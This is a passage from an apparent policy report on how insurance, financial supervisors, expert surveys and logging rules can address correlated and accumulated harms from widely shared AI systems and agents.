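Liability can influence firms through the price of insurance. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of an AI failure that costs 100,000 euros. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will hardly ever see more than 130, which would cost 13 million euros. If all the firms depend on one model that fails for everyone at once, the average cost is the same, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 claims, which would cost 1 billion euros.

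To be sure it could pay, the insurer would need about 990 million euros beyond the 10 million it collects for expected claims. If holding this capital costs 5 per cent a year, it adds 4,950 euros to each firm's 1,000-euro premium. A firm with a less common model would add less to the insurer's risk, so the insurer could charge it less. Premiums could therefore reward firms for using different tools, which competition alone often fails to do.

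The insurers Great American, AIG and W. R. Berkley were looking to exclude AI-related liabilities from cover, according to Fernández Ashman and colleagues. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A firm without cover has more reason to be careful, but if it goes bankrupt, its victims may get nothing. Liability insurance also covers only harm for which someone is legally liable, so premiums will not reflect other harm.

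### Supervisors who look at the whole market

Financial supervisors do not have to prove that one firm harmed one person, and they have begun to study how AI systems behave together. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to central bankers, that AI agents responding alike to the same triggers could worsen price swings when markets are under stress. She argued that supervisors must ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what the agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

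Her warning concerns the future, since trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank already runs exercises in which firms say how they would react to a market shock, learn what the others would do and then react again. It is now working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate markets and find out which features make AI agents herd. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank had cited such testing when it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

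Breeden suggested that the simulations could also test remedies. One would be to add public goals, such as market stability, to the agents' own goals. Like the staggered selling in Kohli's simulation, this would probably have to be compulsory for every firm. Another would be a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch for use when faulty AI models cause a collapse. But agents can cause a collapse without being faulty, as the programs did in 2010. If prices triggered the halt, nobody would have to find a fault first.

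She also asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. This would help little if both banks relied on the same failed software, and she raised the possibility of requiring completely separate back-up systems.

Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to involve a person in every action an agent takes. In payments, regulators and the industry still have to settle who is liable when an agent buys the wrong thing. If a shopping agent wastes 3 euros, few customers will bother to dispute it. A rule requiring automatic refunds for such errors would give whoever pays the refunds a reason to prevent the errors.

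In a news report, Seers (2026) presented the speech as a change after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough. Breeden was more tentative in the speech itself, saying that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed but not proposing any.

International guidance still concentrates on individual firms. The June draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) listed four ways in which AI could threaten financial stability: dependence on a few suppliers, correlated behaviour in markets, cyber risks, and poor models, data or governance. The Board coordinates national financial authorities but cannot bind them. One of the draft's 12 recommended practices covered supplier risks, including concentration, but none was devoted to correlated behaviour, which a firm cannot detect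 from its own records.

Under the draft, firms could apply lighter controls to less important or less risky uses. If 200 lenders each have half a per cent of the market and use the same tool to reject applicants, each could reasonably consider its own use minor, although the tool would screen every borrower in the country.

One of the draft's case studies shows how people can supervise a system that makes too many decisions to check individually. A large bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud, and an AI agent proposes new detection rules. Staff review each rule before it takes effect instead of each payment. According to the draft, the agent helped cut fraud losses by more than 20 per cent within a year, although there was no comparison group. Reviewing rules takes far fewer hours, but a mistaken approval can affect thousands of legitimate payments before anyone notices.

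The final guidance of 15 October 2026 is stricter about AI agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The Board also withdrew its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the Board's warning that agents can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. An agent that makes a million low-risk payments might never reach a trigger that applies to single actions. Firms could add a second trigger for the daily total.

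### What 272 experts expect

Many of these risks have little track record, so researchers have asked experts to estimate them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

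The experts considered 24 risks, and for most questions rated only those in their own field. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They rated each risk once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

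| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards (95% range) | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

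The order of the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. Loss of human agency and risks from interacting AI agents were among the 24 risks, but neither reached the top five, and neither was among the five that experts most often named as one of their three greatest concerns. Only 27 per cent of experts chose the most common concern, weapons and cyberattacks, compared with the 12.5 per cent that random choices would produce. Overreliance ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. Competitive dynamics is a social dilemma, but in the study it means companies or states racing to develop and deploy AI, not firms that delegate small decisions.

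This does not show that accumulated harm is minor. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a sudden attack may be easier to place on their scale than gradual social change. A loss of $100 billion, spread over 8 billion people and five years, is $2.50 per person per year. Hardly anyone would notice that loss, and an expert picturing visible disasters could easily overlook it.

Experts agreed more about responsibility. They typically rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies at 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. They rated people affected by AI decisions at 2 or 3 for responsibility but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. In the Cambridge Centre's survey of AI in finance, regulators most often held the financial firm responsible. Both views have some merit for small decisions, because a developer can correct a model that thousands of firms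 use, but those firms choose how many decisions to give it. A flat charge on developers would reduce the number of decisions only if developers passed it on as a price per decision.

More evidence would not settle every disagreement. Saeri and colleagues give the example of whether companies that supply computing power and data should be responsible for risks from interacting agents. The answer depends partly on how far up the supply chain responsibility should extend.

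Surveys like this record what specialists worry about and whom they would hold responsible, which may help a government judge how much support a rule would have. They cannot establish whether a harm is occurring or how common it is. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who study a risk may be unusually worried about it. In earlier forecasting research, subject experts often rated extreme outcomes much more likely than people with good forecasting records did.

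The study also did not cover which safeguards work. Experts expected safeguards to reduce the chance of a catastrophe caused by competitive dynamics from about 17 to 7 per cent, but each may have imagined different measures, so the expected drop is not evidence for a tax, a quota or any other particular instrument.

### Thresholds, records and borders

A threshold applied to each system separately could lead a vendor to divide the handling of a benefit claim among five programs, each with a task narrow enough to look exempt. Regulators could prevent this by judging the five programs together, much as the Court of Justice required Ireland to do with small peat projects. They could also base duties on the total number of decisions made with a tool by all its users.

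Someone would have to count the decisions to measure their accumulated effects. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organisations that use them must normally keep the logs for at least six months. Nobody has to combine logs from different organisations. Six months may also be too short. If the rule had applied to German petrol stations and they had kept logs only for the minimum period, they would have deleted the records of the first months before most of the rise in margins occurred.

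Combined records would make it easier to show the overall effect of an industry's systems than to show which firm harmed which person. The petrol researchers could estimate how much margins rose in a local market, but not how much one station's program added to one driver's bill. A market-wide estimate can justify a tax, a quota or a reporting rule, but a driver seeking compensation would usually also need the figure for their own bill. Regulators are therefore better placed than courts to deal with this kind of harm.

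National regulators, however, may see only part of an accumulated harm. Providers will report serious incidents to the authority of the EU country where they happened, so a harm spread thinly over 27 countries could look unimportant in each. Breeden called for more international cooperation because AI's effects can cross borders through shared technology and global financial firms. The AI Act applies to foreign companies when the output of their systems is used in the EU, but stock exchanges and their supervisors can halt only the trading they control. A program that sells futures in Chicago can push down share prices in Frankfurt without placing any orders there.
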